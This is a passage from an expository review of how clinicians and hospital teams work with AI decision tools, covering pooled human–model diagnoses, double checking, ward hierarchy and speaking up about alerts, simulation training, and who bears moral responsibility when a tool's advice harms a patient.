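Pooling doctors' diagnoses also makes errors more likely in some cases. If 60% of doctors would choose the same wrong diagnosis and the rest would choose the right one, a majority of three doctors will be wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. A misleading tool could create this situation by pushing many doctors towards the same mistake.

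Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled physicians' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. The physicians had entered 40,762 lists of diagnoses on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most likely diagnoses for every case.

Software matched different names for the same disease and gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia followed by a blood clot in the lung, and a model lists the clot followed by heart failure. If both lists count equally, the clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the clot tops the combined list. The researchers instead gave more weight to more accurate sources. They set the weights using one part of the cases and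 tested them on the rest.

The five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians, yet adding physicians' answers still improved the results. Groups of physicians improved more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

A weaker team member can help because she makes different mistakes. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. The model with the fewest misses missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases, and physicians missed it in 49%. The published figures imply that this model and an individual physician both missed it in about 24% of cases. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed it in only 17%, so some cases were hard for both.

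Pooling also has to put the right diagnosis near the top of the combined list, which is easier when the contributors make different mistakes. If one physician wrongly suggests gout, another an infection and a model a fracture, each of these gets support from only one contributor, while a right diagnosis that two of them also suggest gets more. If five copies of one model repeat a mistake, that mistake gets five times the support.

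The physicians answered separately on the platform and never saw the models' diagnoses, so these results don't show how well a team would do if its members talked to a language model and to each other. None of the physicians could defer to a model, relax because a colleague was also checking, or talk others out of a correct answer. The Max Planck Society, whose researchers led the work, also notes that the study used written case descriptions and did not examine treatment. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may miss fewer diagnoses that physicians would supply.

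A hospital that used pooling would still have to give the combined answer to a doctor, who might stop checking it if it was usually right.

### When a second check is worth having

The safest way to keep two judgements separate is for the second person to assess the case before seeing the tool's answer or her colleague's. Otherwise, she may only confirm what is already on the screen. The hospital also needs a rule for settling disagreements that doesn't use the tool's answer as the tiebreaker. It might ask a third person to decide, or order a test that would distinguish between the two diagnoses.

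A second person can catch more of a tool's errors by checking different information than by looking at the same screen. If a prescribing tool fails to flag a dangerous drug because the patient's record lacks a recent kidney result, two doctors who read only that record will both miss the danger. A pharmacist who phones the laboratory or the family doctor might get the result and catch the error.

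People loaf less when their duties are clear. In experiments from 1981, Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané asked people to cheer as loudly as they could, and found that they made more effort when they believed others could identify their individual contribution. A hospital could record each checker's conclusion separately instead of collecting two signatures on one form.

Dividing the work is sometimes better than having two people check everything. Suppose two pharmacists both check every drug and every dose, and each is less careful because the other is also checking. At the rates in the last row of the table, they miss 32.6% of errors. If one checks all the drugs and the other all the doses, and each works as carefully as someone with sole responsibility, they miss 30% with half as much checking.

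A second check also has fewer errors left to find. In the earlier example, a 10-minute check of a tool that was wrong in 2% of cases saved 16 minutes on average. It found 80% of the errors, leaving 0.4% of cases wrong, so an independent second check would save only 3.2 minutes, less than the 10 minutes it takes. If each error were as bad as losing 10,000 minutes instead of 1,000, the second check would save 32 minutes, or 16 if the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.5. Both savings exceed 10 minutes, which is a reason to keep double checks for decisions that could seriously harm a patient.

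A hospital can measure the correlation between two people's misses by having them separately check the same mix of good recommendations and 100 faulty ones. If each person misses 30 errors, and 20 of those are the same, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. The hospital could then have the same people check similar cases as a pair, to see how many more errors get through when each knows the other is checking.

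## How rank and communication in clinical teams shape the use of a tool

Many people on a hospital ward have less power to stop an error than a pharmacist who checks prescriptions. The person who sees a tool's alert often can't order the treatment, and the person who can order it may not know facts that would show the alert is wrong. Whether the tool helps the patient therefore depends partly on whether they talk and listen to each other.

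### One alert on a ward

Suppose a tool warns that a man recovering from surgery may have sepsis, mainly because his pulse is fast. The alert goes to his nurse, who can call a doctor but can't prescribe antibiotics. The junior doctor on duty can prescribe them, and the consultant, the senior doctor in charge, can overrule her. The ward pharmacist knows that the patient missed his usual dose of a drug that slows the heart, which could explain the pulse. The tool's data don't include the missed dose.

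| Step | Who has to do it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Nurse | She is busy with another patient, or has learned to ignore false alarms |
| Pass it on | Nurse | She doubts the alert, or expects the doctor to brush her off |
| Add what the tool lacks | Pharmacist | She hasn't heard about the alert, or assumes that the tool has allowed for the missed dose |
| Decide on treatment | Junior doctor | She follows the alert without asking anyone, or puts the call off |
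| Object to a bad decision | Anyone | They keep quiet because of rank, or speak and get no hearing |

A hospital can choose who receives an alert first. Boussina and colleagues sent COMPOSER's sepsis alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time. A hospital can also arrange a back-up in case the nurse misses the alert. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, the patient's nurse got an alert when a vital sign had been abnormal for 10 minutes. If nobody acknowledged it, the nurse got a reminder 15 minutes later, and after 30 minutes the senior nurse got an alert too. This helps when a nurse is busy, but a nurse can acknowledge an alert without assessing the patient.

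Passing the warning on is harder for some nurses than for others. One nurse interviewed for *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* said it can take a senior nurse to get a doctor's attention: "I feel graduates get fobbed off a little bit". A senior nurse in the same study described insisting on an emergency call against a consultant's wishes. Staff interviewed for *Recognising the deterioration of patients in acute care wards* all placed the consultant at the top of the ward team. Consultants decided which patients to review first and made the major decisions about care.

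The pharmacist's fact will correct the alert only if she realises that it matters, mentions it and persuades the doctor. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of success if the previous one succeeded. The correction then reaches the patient 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the hospital got everyone to speak up every time, that would rise only to 49%, because the pharmacist would still sometimes fail to realise that the fact matters and the doctor would still sometimes remain unpersuaded.

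### Knowing who knows what, and saying it

Transactive memory, an idea the psychologist Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s, is a team's shared knowledge of which member or tool has which information. A nurse who knows that the pharmacist understands drug interactions doesn't have to memorise them herself. But she needs an accurate picture of what the others know, and this is harder to form for a tool than for a pharmacist. A doctor who believes the sepsis tool has already allowed for missed doses has no reason to ask about them. The sales forecasters studied by Balakrishnan and colleagues made smaller errors when they could see which information an algorithm used, so a list of the tool's inputs might also help a ward team.

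Speaking up means voicing a concern, question or correction to colleagues, including those of higher rank. People often stay silent because they fear embarrassment or conflict, or aren't sure they are right. Speaking up is easier in a team with psychological safety, a shared belief that members can raise concerns and admit mistakes without suffering for it.

A tool could make it easier for junior staff to speak up by giving them something to point to besides their own opinion. *Qualitative Study of Pediatric Early Warning Systems' Impact on Interdisciplinary Communication* reports something like this from two children's cancer hospitals that had introduced a warning score for deteriorating patients. Nurses at both said the score empowered them to talk to physicians, and one ward physician thought it had given their concerns "a stronger voice". But at one of the hospitals, some nurses and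 physicians felt that it had weakened nurses' judgement between scheduled assessments. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a normal score may also find it harder to get a doctor to come.

### Intensive-care teams and a ventilator

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, looked for this effect in 180 physicians and nurses from a Swiss intensive care unit. Each of the 45 four-person teams had to diagnose and treat a mannequin simulating a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and everyone had at least six months' experience with it. It gave no diagnosis, so it was quite different from a sepsis alert or a chatbot.

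A trained observer who didn't know the study's hypotheses coded 9,850 events from the videos. The codes covered getting information from a colleague or, as a separate code, from the ventilator, using other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis, and speaking up, which meant contradicting what the team was saying or doing. A second observer coded a tenth of the material as a check. Two senior physicians separately scored each team's clinical work against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

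They then tested whether one kind of event directly followed another more often than expected by chance. Suppose 5% of all events are instances of speaking up. By chance, speaking up would directly follow about 5 of every 100 consultations of the ventilator. If it followed 15 of them, the z-value would be roughly 10 / √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.6. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

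| Sequence | z, higher-performing teams | z, lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the ventilator, then propose a hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consult the ventilator, then speak up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consult a colleague, then propose a hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consult a colleague, then speak up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

People in the better teams were more likely than usual to speak up right after consulting the ventilator. People in both kinds of team were less likely than usual to speak up after consulting a colleague, although the result for the weaker teams was just short of statistical significance. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often they showed any of the five behaviours.

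The evidence that better teams made more use of the ventilator is stronger for speaking up than for hypotheses. For hypotheses, the gap between the z-scores of 3.01 and 1.55 could easily be due to chance if both groups of teams contributed similar numbers of events. (The paper reports a p-value of 0.012 for the 1.55, but a z-score of that size corresponds to about 0.12.) The events also came from only 45 teams, so a few talkative teams could have strongly influenced the results.

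The researchers only observed when people consulted the ventilator, so these findings don't show that it caused anyone to speak up. A nurse who already suspects a mistake may check the ventilator for evidence before she objects. Scenarios involving breathing problems might also give a team more reason both to look at the ventilator and to disagree about treatment.

The negative link between asking colleagues questions and raising objections may also have a harmless explanation. One question to a colleague often leads to another, and because the analysis looked only at the next event, a run of questions would make objections look rare. Or a colleague's answer may have settled the doubt. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign which teams see a tool's information and then count the objections.

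Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable raising doubts that come from a machine than from a person. They also warn that staff who get used to hiding behind the technology may stop voicing equally good doubts of their own.

### When each person holds different facts

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, ran a non-medical experiment. They asked 215 German-speaking students in 81 teams to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate was the one with the most good points relative to bad ones. Everyone received 16 of the 40 facts about the candidates. The other 24 were split between three sets of notes so that each set made the wrong candidates look better.

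| Candidate | In any one set of notes | In all the notes together |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, the right choice | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Each of the other three | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and teams usually handle it badly. They tend to discuss facts that everyone already knows, partly because other members can confirm them, and they often settle on whichever option most people preferred at the start. On a ward, the nurse, the pharmacist and the doctor might all discuss the patient's pulse without anyone mentioning the missed dose.

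Some teams had three people. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3.5. In these teams, Alex had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In a third set of teams, Alex replaced one of the three people and had only that person's notes, so it recommended a wrong candidate. Participants knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

| | Three people | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with a third of the notes |
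|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known to everyone that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Facts in only one set of notes that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

With four candidates, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate, but the students may not have reasoned any better. Alex had already put the facts together, so a team that simply asked for its recommendation and followed it would have been right.

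The partly informed AI brought more facts into the discussion than teams of people did alone, but it made no difference to the final choice. With 28 teams in that group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. These teams still favoured the facts everyone knew about as much as teams without an AI did. In all eight of these teams that chose Gamma, someone had preferred it from the start.

New problems also appeared. Students trusted the partly informed Alex less and questioned its answers more. They talked more about facts that only Alex had than about facts that only one person had, apparently because nobody could confirm Alex's facts. Zercher and colleagues think that not being able to check them made students doubt everything Alex told them.

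Some distrust of Alex was reasonable, since its recommendation was wrong, but teams still needed to use its facts. They rejected the recommendation fairly often, with only 41% choosing the candidate Alex recommended, compared with 79% when it had all the facts. They were much worse at using its facts, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether Alex was unreliable or just lacked information. If they had known that it had one of the three sets of notes, they would have had good reason to treat its facts as reliable and its recommendation as provisional.

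Most hospital tools are more like the partly informed AI. A sepsis model has the recorded laboratory results and vital signs, but not what the patient's daughter told the nurse an hour ago. Still, the participants were students using an old language model, and the teams with the partly informed AI had one fewer person in the discussion.

### Nurses who intend to override alerts

A nurse who disagrees with an alert can discuss it with a colleague or dismiss it alone. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) asked 239 nurses at a large Romanian hospital to read short scenarios and rate how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation. The nurses also answered questions about psychological safety, alert fatigue (becoming numb to alerts after seeing too many) and moral distress (the strain of knowing the right thing to do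 but feeling unable to do it).

The researchers sorted the nurses into three groups, which they describe as over-trusting (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant to AI (32.2%). The method doesn't fully support these labels, because the sorting used six measures of workload and wellbeing and none of trust. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least strained, and the researchers later found that they also had the lowest intention to override alerts, but this doesn't show that they would follow a wrong alert.

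Nurses with more alert fatigue reported much stronger intentions to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, override intention averaged 9.4 among the third of nurses with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 among the third with the most. After adjustment for other factors, intentions were still stronger among nurses with more alert fatigue, more moral distress and less psychological safety. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and intention to override, and this part of the link was weaker among nurses who felt safer in their teams. Together, the measures explained 34% of the variation in override intention between nurses.

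Some of these links may come from the wording of the questionnaire items. One fatigue item was "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them", which is very close to an intention to override. An item on moral distress asked about pressure to follow a recommendation that conflicts with one's own judgement. A nurse could score highly on all three measures simply because they think the alerts are poor.

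The survey measured nurses' intentions at one time, so it can't show what they did or which problem came first. Fatigue might lead nurses to override alerts, or nurses who already distrust the software might find its alerts more tiring. The hospital was still introducing its AI tools, only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of them, and no records of real overrides were available. An intention to override an alert also doesn't show that the nurse would be wrong to do so. In one scenario, the software had flagged a stable patient as high-risk, and dismissing that alert could be good nursing.

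Clej and colleagues suggest cutting unnecessary alerts, which would be welcome anyway, and strengthening psychological safety. Researchers would need records of actual overrides and direct observation to find out whether nurses in psychologically safer teams override fewer alerts, or override the same number but tell a colleague why.

### When a colleague argues about the advice

Very few experiments seem to have directly varied whether a consultant endorses or rejects a tool's advice in front of her juniors. The closest is probably *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), in which the pressure on physicians came from lower-ranking staff. In that experiment, 38 physicians prescribed fluids and blood pressure drugs for six simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation that was supposedly an AI's.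 Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

For one of the unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. She persuaded two of the 38 physicians to accept a recommendation they had intended to stop. Both were junior, but with numbers this small that could easily be chance. The low number is reassuring, but the physicians had only just met the nurse, and a consultant who will write a junior doctor's next reference might be more persuasive.

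Juniors also asked for a second opinion more often than seniors did (70% of the time versus 28%). Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations themselves, and the study's headline figure of 92% includes cases in which they only asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. That may be true, but the experiment gave physicians no senior colleague to consult, and on a busy night a junior would first have to reach one.

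Senior doctors can also be wrong when they reject advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, doctors made diagnoses from ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Junior residents who rejected it were right in 8 of 48 cases (by subtraction from the published totals), so professors had some basis for rejecting it more often. But a team that always adopts its professor's view will also adopt her mistaken rejections.

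A direct test of seniors' influence would randomly assign junior doctors to hear a senior colleague endorse the tool's advice, reject it or give no opinion. The advice would need to be right in some cases and wrong in others. If all the advice were wrong, researchers couldn't tell whether a senior's rejection made juniors more discerning or just more obedient. The test could also vary whether juniors record their own view first.

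### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. As in the pilot-selection task, each member knows something that the others don't. Unlike the students in that task, the specialists also differ in status.

Much of the research on tumour boards and AI compares a model's recommendations with the board's decisions, as *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* did for 100 patients at a Turkish hospital, but doesn't examine how the members talk to each other. *The role of artificial intelligence in postoperative clinical decision-making for pancreatic cancer* suggests why the recommendations and decisions can differ. An experienced pathologist may notice a pattern under the microscope that never gets into her written report, so the model can't use it and the board can use it only if she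 mentions it.

Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, used a model in 16 simulated team meetings at four hospitals. The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of surgery and sorts patients into four risk groups. Each team discussed the same 24 patients, half with the model's estimate and half without.

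The paper's table of individual cases shows that the teams chose the same risk group as the model in 36 of 48 decisions when they could see its estimate, and in 41 of 48 when they couldn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the teams simply adopted the model's answer. Nearly half of the disagreements involved patients the model placed in the highest risk group.

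Participants liked the support, mainly because they thought it would make care more consistent, but they wanted to remain free to overrule it. These opinions are mostly those of surgeons, who made up 19 of the 28 clinicians and 10 of the 12 people interviewed. The interviewer had also run the training and the simulations, which may have discouraged criticism. The study included no deliberate errors and didn't vary who spoke first, so it can't show whether a radiologist would have challenged a lead surgeon who agreed with a wrong estimate.

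### What simulation could train and test

Simulation lets a team practise handling a tool's mistakes without harming a patient. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) proposes what this training should cover. Before a scenario, instructors would explain the AI's role, what information it has and its known limits. During the scenario, staff would practise asking for information that only the AI has, and overriding the AI when it is wrong. Afterwards, the team would discuss how each member responded to the AI's mistake. For the patient with the fast pulse, that discussion might reveal that the pharmacist had thought of the missed dose and assumed everyone else had too.

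Instructors would need new ways to measure success. The established checklists for teamwork in anaesthesia, surgery and emergencies cover how people deal with each other, but Shaikh and Eppich point out that they don't capture whether a team gets the right information out of an AI or overrides it for good reasons. They also want simulated AIs to be as slow, uncertain and fallible as real ones, because staff who practise with an ideal assistant may be unprepared for the one on their ward.

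A hospital also has to decide what the tool may do before training staff to work with it. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked 19 data scientists and 61 intensive-care clinicians what AI should be allowed to do. Both groups favoured letting AI monitor patients' data without human input, and both wanted people to lead on diagnosis and prescribing. If a hospital followed their advice, nurses and doctors would still have to judge the alerts.

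There is no evidence yet that the proposed training works. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees from simulation into clinical work. Skills learned in simulation may be hard to apply there. In the Swiss simulations, instructors took care to make participants feel safe, and none of the teams had worked together before. A nurse who corrects a stranger in a simulation may still hesitate to correct the consultant she works with every day.

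## How users reason about moral choices and their own responsibility

A doctor who harms a patient by following a tool's bad advice may be morally responsible for the harm, or she may have a good excuse. How responsible she feels may differ from how responsible she is. She may feel that the software decided, although she signed the order, or blame herself for an error nobody could have caught. The tool may also have changed the moral choice, for instance by ranking patients according to a view of fairness she would reject if she saw it written down.

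### What makes someone responsible

Philosophers usually give two conditions for being morally responsible for an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the person must have enough control over what she does and be sufficiently aware of what she is doing. According to the entry, she may need to be aware of the action itself, whatever makes it wrong, its likely consequences, and the alternatives.

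Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, apply the two conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluid and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Some of the fluid a patient loses never gets into the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. Suppose a doctor follows such a recommendation, and the patient's lungs fill with fluid.

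The clinician controlled the final decision because she could have refused the software's recommendation. She knew that she was giving fluid, that too much can harm a patient, and that she could have given less. None of this depends on her understanding how the software reached its recommendation. If she could easily see that the patient's legs were swollen, the software's opacity is a poor excuse.

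Suppose there were no visible signs, and an error in the laboratory's data feed had misled the tool. The doctor had no reason to expect harm, so her ignorance would normally excuse her, unless she was to blame for it, for example because she had skipped training on how to spot such errors.

Blame is harder to judge when a doctor checks a reliable tool's advice a little less each month. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has argued that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they knew was wrong when they did it. A doctor who skipped training may meet this test, but one who gradually stopped checking may never have done anything that struck her as wrong. Other philosophers find this test too lenient. A babysitter who forgets a baby's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy. On this view, a doctor who knows that her tool makes mistakes can be to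 blame for not checking, even if she wasn't thinking about those mistakes at the time.

Neither view implies that she is to blame for every error a check would have caught, since even a doctor who checks as often as she should will miss some. Blame depends on whether her habits were reasonable, given what she could know about the tool and the stakes.

Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician meets both conditions for the final decision, but they consider this account incomplete. She can't change how the system interprets the data or be sure that its reasoning matches her intentions, and her workload affects how closely she checks its advice. They argue that if she works out the best treatment herself, the tool adds little, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she weakens her own control and knowledge.

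This seems too stark, because a clinician can check selectively without repeating all the tool's work. But she can do this only if somebody has told her where the tool tends to fail, and telling her is usually up to the developer and the hospital.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when nobody seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible for a harm. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would create such gaps.

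Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manual tells the owner what a machine will do, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for what happens in normal use. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. When a machine keeps learning after it is sold, its rules change as it runs, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do and the owner has no manual that describes its behaviour. Matthias argued that neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he thought it unrealistic to expect society to give such machines up.

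One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a patient distress and expense, but Matthias argues that the programmer did the best he could and can't justly be held responsible if the machine's limits were known beforehand. He also rejects the remedy of having an expert confirm each diagnosis, since the program is meant for places that have no expert.

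Algorithmic decision tools differ from this example because a clinician makes the final decision. But her presence may help less than it seems to, because if she can't judge the advice, or has 40 other patients, she is in much the same position as the missing pathologist. Unlike Matthias's machines, many tools also stop learning before they are released, so their suppliers can test a fixed version thoroughly even if they can't explain each of its answers.

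The argument also fails to distinguish between predicting which errors will happen and predicting how many. Suppose the cancer program raises a false alarm for 3% of healthy patients, and a hospital tests 2,000 healthy patients a year. Nobody can predict which patients will get a false alarm, but the hospital can predict that about 60 will. It can therefore be responsible for deciding that the benefits justify 60 false alarms, and for arranging a second test before anyone starts treatment. Matthias similarly acknowledges that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

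This supports the reply that responsibility stays with the people who chose and deployed the tool. In the example of the waterlogged patient, several people had some control and relevant knowledge.

| Who | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which data the tool uses and how to test it | That some fluid losses never reach the record |
| Hospital | Whether to buy the tool, and how many patients each doctor has | How often it errs on the hospital's own patients |
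| Doctor | Whether to give the fluid | How the patient looked |

For this kind of reason, Habli and colleagues want judgements of responsibility to include developers and safety engineers. But they think that none of the people involved fully meets the traditional conditions for being morally responsible for the system's decisions, and that our idea of responsibility needs to change.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to Bleher and Braun's *Diffused responsibility* (2022), he argues that people already assign responsibility in complicated cases. For example, we hold owners responsible for damage their pets cause, even when the owners had no direct control and couldn't have foreseen it. The comparison works well for deciding who should pay but less well for assigning blame, because we can expect a careful owner to pay for a broken vase without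 thinking she did anything wrong.

Bleher and Braun argue that a tool spreads responsibility over many people, and that a gap in responsibility appears only when an organization manages this badly. Their example is a digital tumour board, software that scores the treatment options for a patient with breast cancer. If its recommendation harms her, she might hold the treating doctor, the head of department, the hospital or the developer responsible. Each may assume that someone else is responsible, as bystanders at an accident may each wait for another to call an ambulance. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who monitors the tool's errors, who can switch it off, and who explains a bad outcome to the patient.

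Some harms will still be nobody's fault, because everyone took reasonable care and the tool failed anyway. Matthias accepts that this already happens with ordinary accidents, and that society then shares the cost. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether learning machines make such cases much more common, or whether people who benefit from them are calling avoidable harms accidents. Matthias himself later came to emphasize the power of those people, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

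### Whether feeling accountable makes people check

How responsible people feel might affect how carefully they check an algorithm's advice. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings warned that a decision aid could become a "moral buffer" that lets its users feel less responsible for what they do with it. Her paper is mainly about military systems, where an obvious worry is that operators will feel less responsible for the people their weapons kill.

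Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions may not improve how they use automation. In a simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots whom the researchers had made accountable did not perform significantly differently from the others. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

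The second finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers could assign pilots to the accountability conditions but couldn't assign how accountable they felt. They also looked for effects of feeling accountable only after seeing that the conditions had made no significant difference. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Some pilots may also have said they felt accountable because they remembered checking. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots, but the pilot results are probably from the same experiment.

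In Skitka's simulated flights, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66). With 39 students, the true value of the larger correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Students' belief that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated almost as strongly with both kinds of error (0.44 and 0.59), so the data can't separate a weak sense of responsibility from confidence in the aid.

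In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made students accountable for different aspects of their work with an imperfect aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Unlike the link among the pilots, this result came from accountability that the researchers controlled.

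The results may differ because professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instructions added little, while students start with much less at stake. If so, clinicians would probably respond more like the pilots. The study of pilots may also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment, in which 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. They may have compensated for the worse aid by checking more. But with an average of 13 students in each of the four groups, the difference could easily have disappeared by chance. Wilkins points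 out in a thesis that most research on accountability looked at people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear how well the findings apply to modern automation.

A hospital that wants to use accountability also has to decide what clinicians must account for. If a doctor has to write a justification when she overrides a tool but not when she follows it, the easiest way to avoid questions is to follow it. This rule could increase over-reliance while making everyone feel more accountable. The hospital could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the doctor agreed with the tool.

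### The sense of having done it oneself

People can also lose some of the feeling that an outcome was their doing, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Researchers can measure it by asking people how much time passed between pressing a button and hearing the sound it caused. People judge this interval as shorter when they pressed the button deliberately than when something else moved their finger. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method with people supervising a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. As the automation did more, people judged the intervals as longer and reported feeling less in control.

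This suggests that automation can weaken the sense of agency. The effect of advice alone could be smaller, because a decision tool leaves the action to the doctor, while an autopilot carries out the manoeuvre itself. Feeling that one caused a sound is also very different from feeling answerable to a patient's family.

Interviews come closer to clinical work, though they can't show cause and effect. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German doctors training as general practitioners, nearly all of whom used AI at least several times a week. Eleven said that responsibility can't pass from the doctor to the AI. The trainees did not think that "the LLM said so" could justify a decision, but they also described relief at having a language model's support. An outside view made decisions feel easier, although it didn't change their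 duties.

Seven participants worried that AI support could make doctors feel less responsible. Several pointed out that GPs often work alone. One said that in hospital they would have called the senior physician, but now they tended to ask the AI. The relief doctors feel when using the AI may therefore come partly from having any second opinion. But a chatbot can't share responsibility for its advice the way a colleague can. One trainee thought that truly sharing responsibility would require the manufacturer to accept legal liability.

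These numbers count only the trainees who raised a point, and others might have agreed with it. The participants were volunteers, the interviewer was also a GP trainee, and few doctors would want to tell a colleague that they let software decide. Three of the 17 still admitted to cases in which an AI's answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so.

In Belgium, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. Both groups placed responsibility with the physician. One patient said, "Responsibility must not be left unclear. There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians were less comfortable with this, because they would have to answer for a system that they couldn't modify or audit. Their unease is reasonable. A hospital that gives clinicians full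 responsibility without any means of finding or fixing the tool's faults may get conscientious staff who worry more but can't check any better. (How outsiders and courts assign blame in such cases is a separate question.)

### The last intensive-care bed

A tool can also affect a decision that has no agreed right answer, unlike the earlier examples, in which the advice turned out to be medically wrong. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it, a woman of 50 and a man of 75. A tool estimates each patient's chance of survival. The woman can expect to live another 30 years if she survives, and the man another 10 if he does.

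| Prediction | Woman, 50 | Man, 75 | Who gets the bed on this basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 80% | 50% | The woman, who has the better chance |
| Chance of survival on an ordinary ward | 60% | 10% | The man, who is in more danger |
| Increase in the chance of survival | 20 points | 40 points | The man, who benefits more |
| Average years of life gained | 6 | 4 | The woman, who gains more years |

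The middle columns contain predictions, which better data could show to be wrong. The last column also depends on a value judgement about what the bed is for, so two doctors who agree on every number can still disagree about who should get the bed, and more data would not settle it.

A score that gives only the chance of survival with the bed puts the woman first, even though giving the bed to the man would save more lives on average. If the hospital faced 100 such pairs and always chose the woman, about 90 people would survive (80 women in intensive care and 10 men on the ward). If it always chose the man, about 110 would survive (50 men in intensive care and 60 women on the ward).

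Errors in the predictions can also change which choice saves more lives. If the man's chance of surviving on the ward were 35% instead of 10%, the bed would raise it by only 15 points, and choosing the woman would save more lives. A doctor who disagrees with the tool needs to know whether she is disputing a prediction or the value judgement. A more accurate tool could resolve her doubts about the 10% estimate, but not an objection that the patients should draw lots because each has an equal claim to treatment.

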